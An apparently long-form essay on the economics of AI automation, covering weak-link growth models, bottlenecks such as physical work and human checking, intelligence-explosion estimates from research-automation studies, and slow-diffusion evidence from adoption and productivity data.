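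If those estimates are roughly right, people now do only about 19 per cent of tasks. In private business, machines take over about 1.7 per cent of the tasks people still do each year. At that pace, the human share would take about 170 years to fall to 1 per cent. At the 4.2 per cent a year that Jones and Tonetti found in the computer industry, it would take about 70 years.

### If AI could do all mental work for nothing

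Jones and Tonetti also ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks now account for a share s of the economy's costs, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

About two-thirds of American output goes to labour. Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for work people could do remotely on a computer, so that work's share of output, s, is one-third. With an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.3, they find that an unlimited supply of such work would raise output by only 18 per cent (more exactly, 19). With the same σ, unlimited software would raise output by just under 1 per cent, because software makes up only about 2 per cent of the economy.

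The 18 per cent gain assumes that the displaced office workers, who make up half the workforce, stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, human labour on those tasks would double, and the same model would give a gain of about 48 per cent. That assumes a great deal of retraining.

The choice of σ matters at least as much. If σ is 0.5, the original gain is 50 per cent, and if it is 0.75, output more than triples. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 based on studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers. One review of those studies gives an average of 0.3, and some recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such figures as upper bounds on σ, because firms can also change which tasks they give to machines, which makes substitution between tasks look easier than it is.

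They find further support in spending on computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of business income that pays for computers has fallen to 3 per cent, from about 4.3 per cent around 2000. If computing could easily replace other inputs, we would expect firms to have spent a growing share on it as it got cheaper. This is good evidence that σ has been below 1 for computing, but weaker evidence about machines that can do whole jobs.

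The formula also applies to all human labour. If machines became infinitely productive overnight at everything people now do, s would be two-thirds. Existing factories, vehicles and power stations would still limit output, so it would at first rise by 60 per cent with σ at 0.3, or triple with σ at 0.5.

The growth that follows the first gain matters more than the gain itself, because investment can increase the number of machines but not the number of people. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests a fifth of its output, that 5 per cent of its capital wears out each year, and that the capital is worth two and a half years' output, so capital grows by 3 per cent a year today. After the 60 per cent gain, capital would grow by about 8 per cent a year, and output would grow with it, faster still as machines improved. If returns that high persuaded people to invest half of output, capital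 would grow by about 27 per cent a year. Even in this extreme case, output would rise in one large step and then keep growing very fast.

Weak links limit output much more than they limit harm. Jones points out in a working paper that damaging a single link can do great harm, and gives the example of someone using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system. By the arithmetic above, such an AI might add less than 1 per cent to output. AI could therefore become much more powerful while economic statistics barely changed.

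### A slow explosion

To look further ahead, Jones and Tonetti model how automation leads to more automation. Output funds research, and research produces ideas that improve machines far more than they improve people. Better machines then take over more tasks, including research tasks, and output rises again. The long-run result depends on the last human tasks, with three possibilities.

In the first, people must always do some essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will probably keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. If σ is 0.3, 5 per cent of tasks stay human for ever and machines become infinitely good at the rest, output rises to about 3.6 times its starting level. After that, the economy can grow only as fast as people get better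 at the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti put that rate at 0.5 per cent a year, which is slower than the economy grows today.

In the second case, machines can do every task by some date. They can then produce more machines without being limited by human labour, and growth accelerates without end. In the third, the share of tasks done by people keeps shrinking towards zero but never reaches it. Growth may then explode or settle at a steady rate, depending on how strongly automation speeds up further automation.

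Jones and Tonetti simulated all three possibilities with two sets of assumptions. In one, machines keep improving as they have across American business. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Machines improve as in business generally | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
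| Economic growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Economic growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Income in 2060 | 13% above the old trend | infinite by about then, unless some essential tasks always need people |

No real economy can have infinite income, so the result means that growth becomes too fast for the model to be useful. In the faster simulation this happens only once the last weak links have gone, but growth has been rising for decades by then, so people would have plenty of warning that something unusual was happening. At 4.2 per cent a year an economy doubles in about 17 years, and at 9.6 per cent it doubles in less than eight.

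People living through the change might not know how it would end. In the slower simulation, the three possible outcomes are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. An economy heading for an explosion would have the same growth figures as one heading for a permanent slowdown, because the tasks that distinguish them would not yet be limiting growth.

The slower simulation is also close to a tipping point. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback with a single number. If the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth explodes when that number is above 1. They calculate 2.06 for the computer industry's pace and 0.95 for business generally, and the lower figure would eventually produce growth of 19 per cent a year. By their rough formula, automating 1.75 per cent of the remaining tasks each year would bring the number to exactly 1, and they estimate the actual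 rate at 1.7 per cent. ChatGPT's estimates of past automation are far too imprecise to distinguish between those rates. The forecast for the next few decades is less sensitive to this difference because the feedback builds up slowly.

The results have also changed between versions. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, income is 19 per cent above trend by 2060 in the January 2026 version and 13 per cent above it in the March version. In the faster simulation, which Jones now calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", his slides from May show growth rising to 13 per cent a year. According to the blog Bayesian Investor, that is the rate for 2040, up from almost 10 per cent in the March version.

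Jones published a further estimate in the summer. Conversable Economist, written by the managing editor of the journal that published the estimate, reports that replacing all mental labour would raise output by 19 per cent. This is almost the same as the earlier figure, although it assumes that mental labour makes up half of all inputs instead of a third. With that share, the formula gives 19 per cent if σ is 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor attributes to Jones. If σ were still 0.3, the gain would be 35 per cent.

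### Will the weak links stay weak?

Critics of these forecasts mostly accept the arithmetic but dispute the assumptions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to the model's assumption that new ideas improve machines at every task together. He expects companies to aim their research at whichever tasks are holding them back, because that is most profitable. The reward for automating a task also grows as fewer are left to people. In the worked example with unlimited machine labour, halving the human share from 10 to 5 per cent adds 300 units of output, and halving it again adds 1,200.

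However, inventors have always had reasons to work on expensive bottlenecks, and the historical rate of automation already includes whatever they achieved. This objection would substantially change the forecast only if AI made research easier to direct, or helped researchers automate tasks where the same effort would have failed before. Coey thinks AI could help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments, though he says the evidence so far is anecdotal.

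He also questions the model's strict division between human tasks and machine tasks. A person who uses AI to do a bottleneck task faster eases the bottleneck without being replaced. This could matter a lot if some tasks stay human for ever, because the long-run growth rate then depends on how fast people improve at them. If AI tools made people 3 per cent better at these tasks each year instead of 0.5 per cent, the economy would keep growing at about 3 per cent a year.

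Another objection is that σ may rise as firms reorganise. A restaurant that can't find waiters can have its customers order at the counter, so a task that looked essential turns out not to be. Jones and Tonetti's model allows machines to take over the waiter's task, but doesn't allow the restaurant to need less waiting at tables. Firms can reorganise far more over decades than over a few years, so estimates of σ from short periods may be too low for a forecast that runs to 2060. But the share of income that goes to computers fell over a quarter of a century in which firms reorganised a great deal, and that fall gives no sign that σ was rising towards 1.

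The most basic objection is that AI may not resemble past automation. The blog Bayesian Investor notes that the data behind the forecasts end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. It predicts that robots will be able to do most ordinary physical work by about 2030, and that the economy will grow by at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. Bottlenecks such as energy would remain, but most would not be shortages of human labour.

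That distinction is important because a shortage of energy slows growth until machines build more power stations, while a shortage of working adults could last for generations. The date of 2030 is a bold guess, though. It rests partly on the assumption that AI's rapid gains on software tasks will carry over to physical ones, but the best recent results with robots are for sorting parts on a production line and for tasks in simulation.

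Jones's side can also point to American income per person, which has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870, through electrification, the car and the computer. Jones suggests that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI might merely do the same for a while. Coey would reply that none of them could do the work of a software engineer. The long record of steady growth is good evidence about machines that take over some tasks, but no past machine could take over nearly all of them.

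### The last task or the last bottleneck?

In the model, every task is essential, so a single task that still needs humans is enough to limit the whole economy. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo instead separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. Growth can't continue indefinitely without bottleneck work. Supplementary work may be valuable, but growth can continue without it.

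*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) gives the exact test for a bottleneck. A task is a bottleneck if, as total output grows without limit, the amount of the task must also grow without limit or the value of one more unit of it does. Electricity supply is probably a bottleneck by this test. Professional football, which Jones and Tonetti's list of lasting human tasks would include, probably isn't. People may always prefer to watch human players, but a shortage of good players won't limit the production of goods such as solar panels.

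If Restrepo is right, output could take off once machines took over the last bottleneck, even if people still had plenty of work that machines couldn't do or that customers didn't want machines to do. People might not notice the change in their own jobs. In Restrepo's model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, and pay falls to what it would cost to have a computer do the same job. The worked example also ends with human and machine labour earning the same. People's share of total income shrinks towards zero because machine labour keeps growing and human labour doesn't.

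#### Physical work

Bara doubts that every bottleneck will disappear so easily. Putting Moravec's observation in economic terms, he argues that moving about and handling objects take far more computing than reasoning does. In his numerical example, a physical task takes ten million times as much computing as a mental one, and the world's supply of computing grows by 22 per cent a year. Machines can do all the mental work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92. During the roughly eighty years in between, about half of all income goes to people who do physical work.

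The length of that gap depends almost entirely on two rough numbers. If computing power doubled every year, a ten-million-fold difference would take 23 years to close instead of 80. Bayesian Investor attributes the delay to a different cause, arguing that robots now mainly need better hardware, which is ordinary engineering. If so, progress would depend less on the supply of chips than on how fast manufacturers could design and build good hands and motors.

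Physical work also limits growth less severely in Bara's example than in Jones and Tonetti's model, because he sets σ between mental and physical work at 1. If people always did the physical work and never got better at it, but computing grew by 20 per cent a year, output would still grow by 10 per cent a year. With σ below 1, the same shortage would eventually bring growth almost to a halt. So economists who agree that robots will never be good electricians could still disagree about how much that would limit growth.

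#### Checking the work

Checking AI's work could also be the last bottleneck. It is partly a new task, so it is hard to fit into a model with a fixed list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti leave new tasks out, and note that when every task is essential, adding one can easily reduce output.

If people have to check everything, the number of checkers limits how much machine work anyone can use, just as a company's experts may limit how many copies of its AI it can run. This limit should rise steadily as machines become more reliable and need less checking, although the MIT projections suggest that the last few percentage points of reliability will take years.

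AI can do some of the checking itself, though more easily for software than for work that calls for judgement. A checker that shares the first system's blind spots will miss the same mistakes, so two AI systems trained in similar ways may be little better than one. Jones mentions a related human task, deciding what is worth doing. For example, somebody still has to choose which matrix to invert, even though computers can do the inversion very quickly.

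A sudden change is more likely when the last human task is checking AI's work than when it is physical work, because people can simply decide to stop checking. A company can stop whenever it likes, and a government can drop a rule that requires a human signature. No such decision would let a robot rewire a house before it had the ability. If machines were already plentiful and only the need for human approval held them back, output could jump on the day the requirement ended, without any new advance in AI, though it would take longer to find out whether the extra output was any good.

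## Could automating AI research make the last stretch sudden?

A system that overtook people at AI research could speed up progress in every other field where they still lead, from law to robotics, because AI research produces better AI. By contrast, machines that beat people at chess did little to help machines overtake them sooner at Go or translation.

AI companies also have a strong reason to automate AI research before any other job. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that other kinds of work have so far mattered to a company trying to win the AI race mainly as a way to raise money. Companies work constantly on automating AI research, so they are unlikely to have left easy gains there, but they have put far less effort into automating most other jobs. If that is right, people might lose their lead in AI research gradually and their remaining leads quickly.

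### What drives the loop and what slows it

Better software lets a company get more research out of the same computers, and the extra research produces still better software. If AI progress keeps accelerating in this way while computing hardware and the number of human researchers stay fixed, this is called a software intelligence explosion.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows why machines that can design better machines might not cause an intelligence explosion, which I. J. Good thought would "unquestionably" follow. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. The outcome depends on the return to research, meaning how many times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles.

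If the return is 2, doubling the research makes software four times as efficient. The same computers can then do four times as much research, which is more than enough for the next doubling, so progress speeds up. If the return is one half, the same doubling makes software only 1.4 times as efficient, and progress slows down even if AI does all the work. In older industries, from farming to computer chips, steady progress has required ever more researchers. AI companies may be able to use their own software as the extra researchers.

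Even a strong feedback loop may last only a while. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of model-building than with others, which would produce "growth spurts". For example, if two processes each use half of a company's computing power and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient, total computing use falls by about half, and further work on that process saves almost nothing. Some improvements are also limited in size. A program that already gets 50 per cent of a chip's possible performance can at best become twice as fast.

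### Two conditions for an explosion

In the standard model of research, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He instead applies the task model of the economy to AI research and separates two kinds of progress: capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much research a unit of computing power produces on those tasks.

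An explosion requires both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster and then waits for people to do theirs. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks, and the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow. Tadepalli calculates a return for each kind of progress, and both have to be above 1:

efficiency return = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

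capability return = 1.16 / ((1 − σ) × 0.86) = 3.45

These are continuous annual growth rates. Efficiency grows at 0.92, or about 2.5-fold a year, and research staff at leading laboratories at 0.86, or about 2.4-fold. Better software shrinks the human-only share of research at a rate of 1.16, so the share falls by more than two-thirds every year. By comparison, Jones and Tonetti estimated that machines take over 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks a year in American business.

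The elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.61 in the main estimate. At that value, halving the human-only share would let a laboratory with unlimited AI labour do almost six times as much research. This is why the capability return is so much higher than the efficiency return.

No one has published a full list of research tasks, so Tadepalli infers the 1.16 from METR's time horizons. He attributes 46 per cent of the growth in these horizons to better software and the rest to more computing power. He then estimates how research work divides between short and long tasks, which implies that each time the horizon doubles, AI can take over about 60 per cent of the work people still do.

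All of these inputs are uncertain, so he ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges.

| | Capability return | Efficiency return |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 3.45 | 1.07 |
| Median simulation | 2.01 | 1.07 |
| 95% of simulations | 0.60 to 8.22 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Simulations with a return above 1 | 85% | 56% |

In 49 per cent of the simulations, both returns were above 1, which produced an explosion. Tadepalli warns that this share is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence and the data are too poor to support a precise figure.

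#### An explosion without a last task

In Tadepalli's model, the share of research tasks that only people can do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. An explosion can still happen if the share shrinks fast enough and efficiency keeps up. Halving the share from 10 per cent to 5 matters as much as halving it from 1 per cent to 0.5, and no single step sets off the acceleration.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model like those used for the spread of disease. It defines a reproduction number that is above 1 when each improvement leads to enough further improvement to more than offset the growing difficulty of research. The number can pass 1 at any level of ability, and before anyone notices an acceleration. Progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1, for example because companies are buying more computers.

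The danger may therefore start before people lose their last advantage in AI research. A company that waits for full automation before taking precautions might find that progress has already been accelerating for a year.

#### How much weight the estimates can bear

The estimated capability return of 3.45 looks comfortably high enough for an explosion, but it depends on a few choices. Tadepalli worked out how research time divides between tasks of different lengths using only 15 METR tasks that take people longer than four hours. Including all tasks longer than one hour would lower the return to about 1.4, as would assuming that research tasks cannot substitute for one another at all. Making both changes would lower it to about 0.5, which is too low for an explosion.

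He also assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. GPT-5's mixed record on tasks near its horizon shows that this is only roughly true. Tasks that call for judgement may need people for longer than their length suggests, and METR's collection contains few such tasks.

Efficiency matters even more, because it was the lower of the two returns in 80 per cent of the simulations. Tadepalli combined four estimates of how fast efficiency grows, ranging from 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. Using only the lowest estimate would give an efficiency return of 0.1, and using only the highest would give 1.4. Among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, none produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest growth.

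The lowest estimate comes from researchers who retrained older kinds of model with and without particular improvements. They found that the gains would have been much smaller without ever larger training runs. If so, software progress might slow sharply once computing power stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that developers looked for improvements that work at large scale because they were building larger models, and might have found different ones with fixed computing power.

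Tadepalli's model leaves out both superhuman research taste and the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which are major omissions. If an AI chooses research directions better than any person, the model counts it only as more efficient at that task, although some forecasts treat such taste as the main cause of an explosion.

### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, imagine AI that handles the whole development cycle, from choosing research questions to testing the results, a point that Tadepalli's model never reaches. Because no human-only tasks remain, only the return to software research matters. According to Tadepalli's summary, they put it between 1 and 4, which is enough for an acceleration. Davidson and Houlden later gave a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4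 to 3.6. A study of computer chess found 0.83.

Eth and Davidson consider two obstacles that could stop the acceleration. Training a new system from scratch takes months, and testing new ideas often requires a lot of computing power. They argue in response that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past. If that continues, both could keep getting faster.

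Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested whether more research work can make up for a shortage of computing power. They use the same elasticity, σ, but here it measures how easily researchers' work substitutes for experiments. If σ is above 1, researchers can get by with fewer or smaller experiments, and an explosion is possible. If it is below 1, a shortage of computing power would soon hold back even a million AI researchers, and an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. They find that implausible, because even a fixed team of people could then produce an explosion.

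They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and looked at how each company's mix of computing power and staff changed as computing got cheaper relative to wages. When they counted all research computing, σ was 2.58, which means computing power and staff substituted easily for each other. When they instead counted experiments close in size to the largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers and experiments go together in fixed proportions.

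The same data support opposite conclusions because the largest models grew so fast. Computing power became cheaper, and companies bought much more of it per employee, which looks like substitution. But full-scale experiments needed so much more computing power each year that the price of running one rose faster than wages.

The data are also weak. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio matters only if the true ratio changed over the decade, in which case the second result could be badly wrong.

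Whitfill and Wu disagree with Eth and Davidson mainly about whether small experiments can stand in for full-scale ones. Better algorithms make experiments more efficient, but they also improve the models that companies want to test, so Whitfill and Wu argue that a company still can't run more full-scale experiments. It can get around this limit by learning from smaller ones. If results from a model one-thousandth the size also hold for the full-size model, the company can run a thousand times as many tests. An explosion would therefore be much more likely if AI became better than people at using small experiments to predict the results of large ones, but nobody has yet measured whether it is.

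### How strong is the loop today?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's current strength with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a return to research of about 1. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. They calculate from these figures that each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for progress to keep accelerating by itself.

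They compare this with what Anthropic's engineers report. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, engineers estimated that a newer Claude model made them four times as productive. Even if that estimate were right, productivity would have risen by only 9 per cent per point, compounded. To reach 15 per cent per point, it would have had to rise more than ninefold.

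Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be about 4 per cent a point.

But these averages could hide a recent change. If AI had contributed nothing over the first 12 points and then doubled the speed of research over the last four, the recent gain would be 19 per cent a point, above the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, so the loop is probably getting stronger. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

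#### From faster staff to faster progress

It is also unclear how much faster people would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that its staff would have to work roughly forty times faster, about ten times the gain it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that five times faster would be enough.

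Much of this difference comes from disagreement over how much experiments limit research. If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' speed, making them four times faster would speed up progress by about 80 per cent on Redwood's figure and 30 per cent on Anthropic's. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models. If researchers' contribution to progress matches their share of the cost, they would have to work eight times faster to double its pace, which is much closer to Redwood's guess than to Anthropic's.

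#### What the laboratories measure

Anthropic now publishes an index of how much of its own research and development AI does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share that Claude "leads" rose from less than 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Claude leads when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude either leads or does large parts under close human direction. Anthropic found no area where Claude works without people.

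The rise from 1 to 26 per cent in six months may look more sudden than the underlying improvement was, because a task counts as led by Claude once it crosses the line between two levels. If many tasks were just below the line in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all across it.

Suppose the index's percentages describe work as people did it before AI, and that the work Claude now leads takes no time at all. About 10 per cent of the work goes no faster than before, and the remaining 64 per cent is shared. On these assumptions, the claim that research is not yet twice as fast holds only if AI makes the shared work less than 1.6 times as fast. AI can therefore be involved in a large share of the work and still have a small effect on speed, because people direct and check most of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review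 had become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

Anthropic made these measurements itself, from Slack messages and other internal records. It rated 378 kinds of work and weighted them by staff time, but published neither the list nor the individual ratings, so outsiders can't check the result. It had even less evidence in February, when it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that nearly all evidence on automated AI research comes from such voluntary and patchy releases.

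The evidence from OpenAI is also mixed. The hundredfold growth in its coding agents' share of computing power suggests that its researchers find them useful. But in Naam's data, the length of task the agents could reliably complete grew more slowly than METR's trend implied. An agent can use far more computing power without taking on much longer tasks. Neither company's data show a self-sustaining acceleration so far.

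### How fast could a closed loop run?

If AI did all the research, the speed of progress would depend mainly on the return to research. The table below shows how long software efficiency would take to double ten times, about a thousandfold improvement. It starts from a doubling every eight months, close to the pace of recent years, and assumes that AI researchers never duplicate one another's work and that nothing else runs short.

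| Return to research | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 38 months | 16 years |
| 1 | 8 months | 6.7 years |
| 1.07 (Tadepalli's estimate for efficiency) | 5 months | 5.5 years |
| 2 | 11 days | 2.2 years |
| 4 | 2 days | 1.6 years |

With a return of 1.07, progress accelerates so slowly that a thousandfold improvement takes about five and a half years instead of almost seven. With twice that return, the later doublings would take days. So an explosion in the economists' sense could be slow enough to plan for or too fast for anyone to respond to, and current estimates of the return are consistent with both.

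The last rows are also unrealistic, because no company could train a new system in two days with current methods. The early doublings, however, could be quicker than in the table if automation sped up research from the start. If people still did 1 per cent of the research and machines did the rest a thousand times faster, automating that last 1 per cent could make research about 11 times faster at once, provided there was enough computing power for both the AI researchers and their experiments. Full automation could therefore still matter as a single event, although Tadepalli's kind of explosion doesn't need it.

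*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that once AI did all the research, the number of automated researchers would grow a hundredfold even if efficiency kept improving only at today's pace. This would take a little over four years if efficiency tripled each year, and two years if it rose tenfold each year, the highest recent estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

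Whether such progress would count as a discontinuity depends partly on how often companies release models. If progress were ten times as fast as today and companies released a model every three months, each model would bring as much progress as two and a half years at today's pace. AI Impacts' method would put it a little over two years ahead of the old trend. On that schedule, a jump of more than ten years would require progress about forty times as fast as today's. Someone who had fitted an accelerating curve to the earlier models might see no jump.

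People outside the company could see a much larger jump than its staff, who would have watched the models improve step by step. If the company kept its models private for a year while progress ran at ten times the usual speed, its next public model would be nine years ahead of the old trend.

The acceleration might not extend to everything people still do better. Cunningham and colleagues think a loop is more likely to start with narrow abilities, such as making training more efficient, because a computer can check the results quickly. AI could then improve rapidly at software and mathematics while making little progress at managing people or rewiring houses. If AI lacked data about those jobs, faster research might not supply it.

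But a system with only narrow abilities might discover something that removes a much broader weakness. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that learns from very few examples and lets a model keep learning while people use it. Dwarkesh Patel named almost exactly this ability as the main thing today's AI lacks. People could then lose their lead in many office jobs at nearly the same time, even if the research that led to the discovery had advanced gradually.

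## Would ordinary life carry on as usual?

Suppose a laboratory announced tomorrow that its AI could do any office job as well as a person. Hospitals, tax offices and insurers would still open the next morning with the same staff, software and rules. Before much changed, each would have to choose a product, connect it to old databases, find out where it fails and decide who is liable for its mistakes. People who expect ordinary life to carry on think this work takes decades, however fast the laboratories move.

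Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, base this view on the claim that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a company develops it. They don't expect progress in the laboratories to stall. They found it strange that more people took up their view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed users in 2025, since their argument allows AI's abilities to improve quickly while the effects come slowly. High test scores are therefore weak evidence against their view, and figures on what people do with AI are a better test of it.

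### Why effects come late

Narayanan's main example is the electric factory. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove every machine through belts and gears. According to *What will be left for us to work on?*, owners first replaced the steam engine with electric power and changed nothing else, which didn't work. The gains came when they realised that electricity could go wherever they needed it, and rearranged the whole floor around the assembly line. They also had to change how they trained, hired and fired people, and the whole process took about 40 years.

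AI's unreliability adds to the delay. Suppose an AI handles 70 of every 100 insurance claims correctly. If it always gets the same kinds of claim right, the insurer can give it those and have people handle the rest. But somebody has to check all hundred if every claim has a 30 per cent chance of going wrong. Both systems would get the same score on most tests. Narayanan's team measured accuracy and reliability separately for models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The reliability measure included how consistent a model's results are, how well it copes with small changes and detects its own failures, and whether people can put those failures right.

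Institutions also restrict what people may do with AI where mistakes could be harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which most American doctors said they used AI, but their uses included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. Malpractice law, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices all discourage doctors from handing over the decision itself. Institutions can also be slow to adopt new technology. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the last century, although the drawbacks of not replacing it are obvious.

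Narayanan and Kapoor think some of these limits should stay, and they call their view a prescription as well as a prediction. It is less certain as a forecast because a country that wanted faster growth, or feared falling behind a rival, could remove many of the limits in a few years.

### What the figures show so far

Many more people have tried AI than rely on it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan cites a 2024 estimate that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The share of American firms that said they used AI, in answer to the same Census Bureau question, rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026. If it kept rising at that pace, half of all firms would use AI by early 2031. That would be quick compared with how factories adopted electricity, although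 a firm can count as a user long before it reorganises its work.

Profits have responded even less. In McKinsey's survey of August 2026, 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37 per cent. In *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*, Krass cites a 2026 working paper in which eight in ten senior executives said AI had affected neither employment nor productivity in their organisations. Executives would notice if output doubled, though they may not notice a gain of 1 or 2 per cent.

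The clearest evidence of where the gains go comes from software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the combined effect.

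| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not estimate how agents that work alone affect releases, because those agents can't release software directly. With the two earlier generations of tools, commits rose to 2.4 times their previous level, but most of that gain did not reach finished products.

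The weak-link model predicts this pattern. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti chose for the whole economy. Narayanan estimates that coding makes up perhaps a third of a software engineer's job. The rest is deciding what to build, checking it and maintaining it. If AI did the coding instantly and nothing else changed, an engineer could finish at most 50 per cent more work. A 30 per cent rise in releases is already more than half of that, so much larger gains would have to come from AI doing the other two-thirds of the job.

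The extra releases may not have reached many people. Demirer and colleagues studied four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. Releases of new apps rose in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves. Narayanan speculates that AI will lead teams to build their own programs instead of buying standard ones. If so, counts of releases and downloads will leave out a growing part of the benefit.

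The evidence on jobs is mixed. Machine translation was close to human quality nearly a decade ago, according to Narayanan, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. He also argues that companies that blamed AI when they laid off software engineers were under financial pressure anyway. But Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, although they saw no widespread displacement.

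Stable employment among software engineers is weaker evidence than it seems. Narayanan rejects the idea that if engineers became ten times as productive, only a tenth as many would be employed. But Demirer and colleagues' figures show developers releasing only 30 per cent more software with AI, so demand has to grow by only 30 per cent to keep them all employed. Nobody yet knows what would happen if they could release ten times as much.

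### Why this time could be faster

AI companies' sales have grown very fast. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News, and The Business Times reported in August 2026 that it had passed $40 billion. Sales are better evidence of usefulness than the number of users, because anyone can try a free chatbot once, but many paying customers may still be experimenting.

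Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can give a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but those people take much longer to build it into their work. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Netflix or Facebook, because the chart stops before growth slowed. ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million users a year later.

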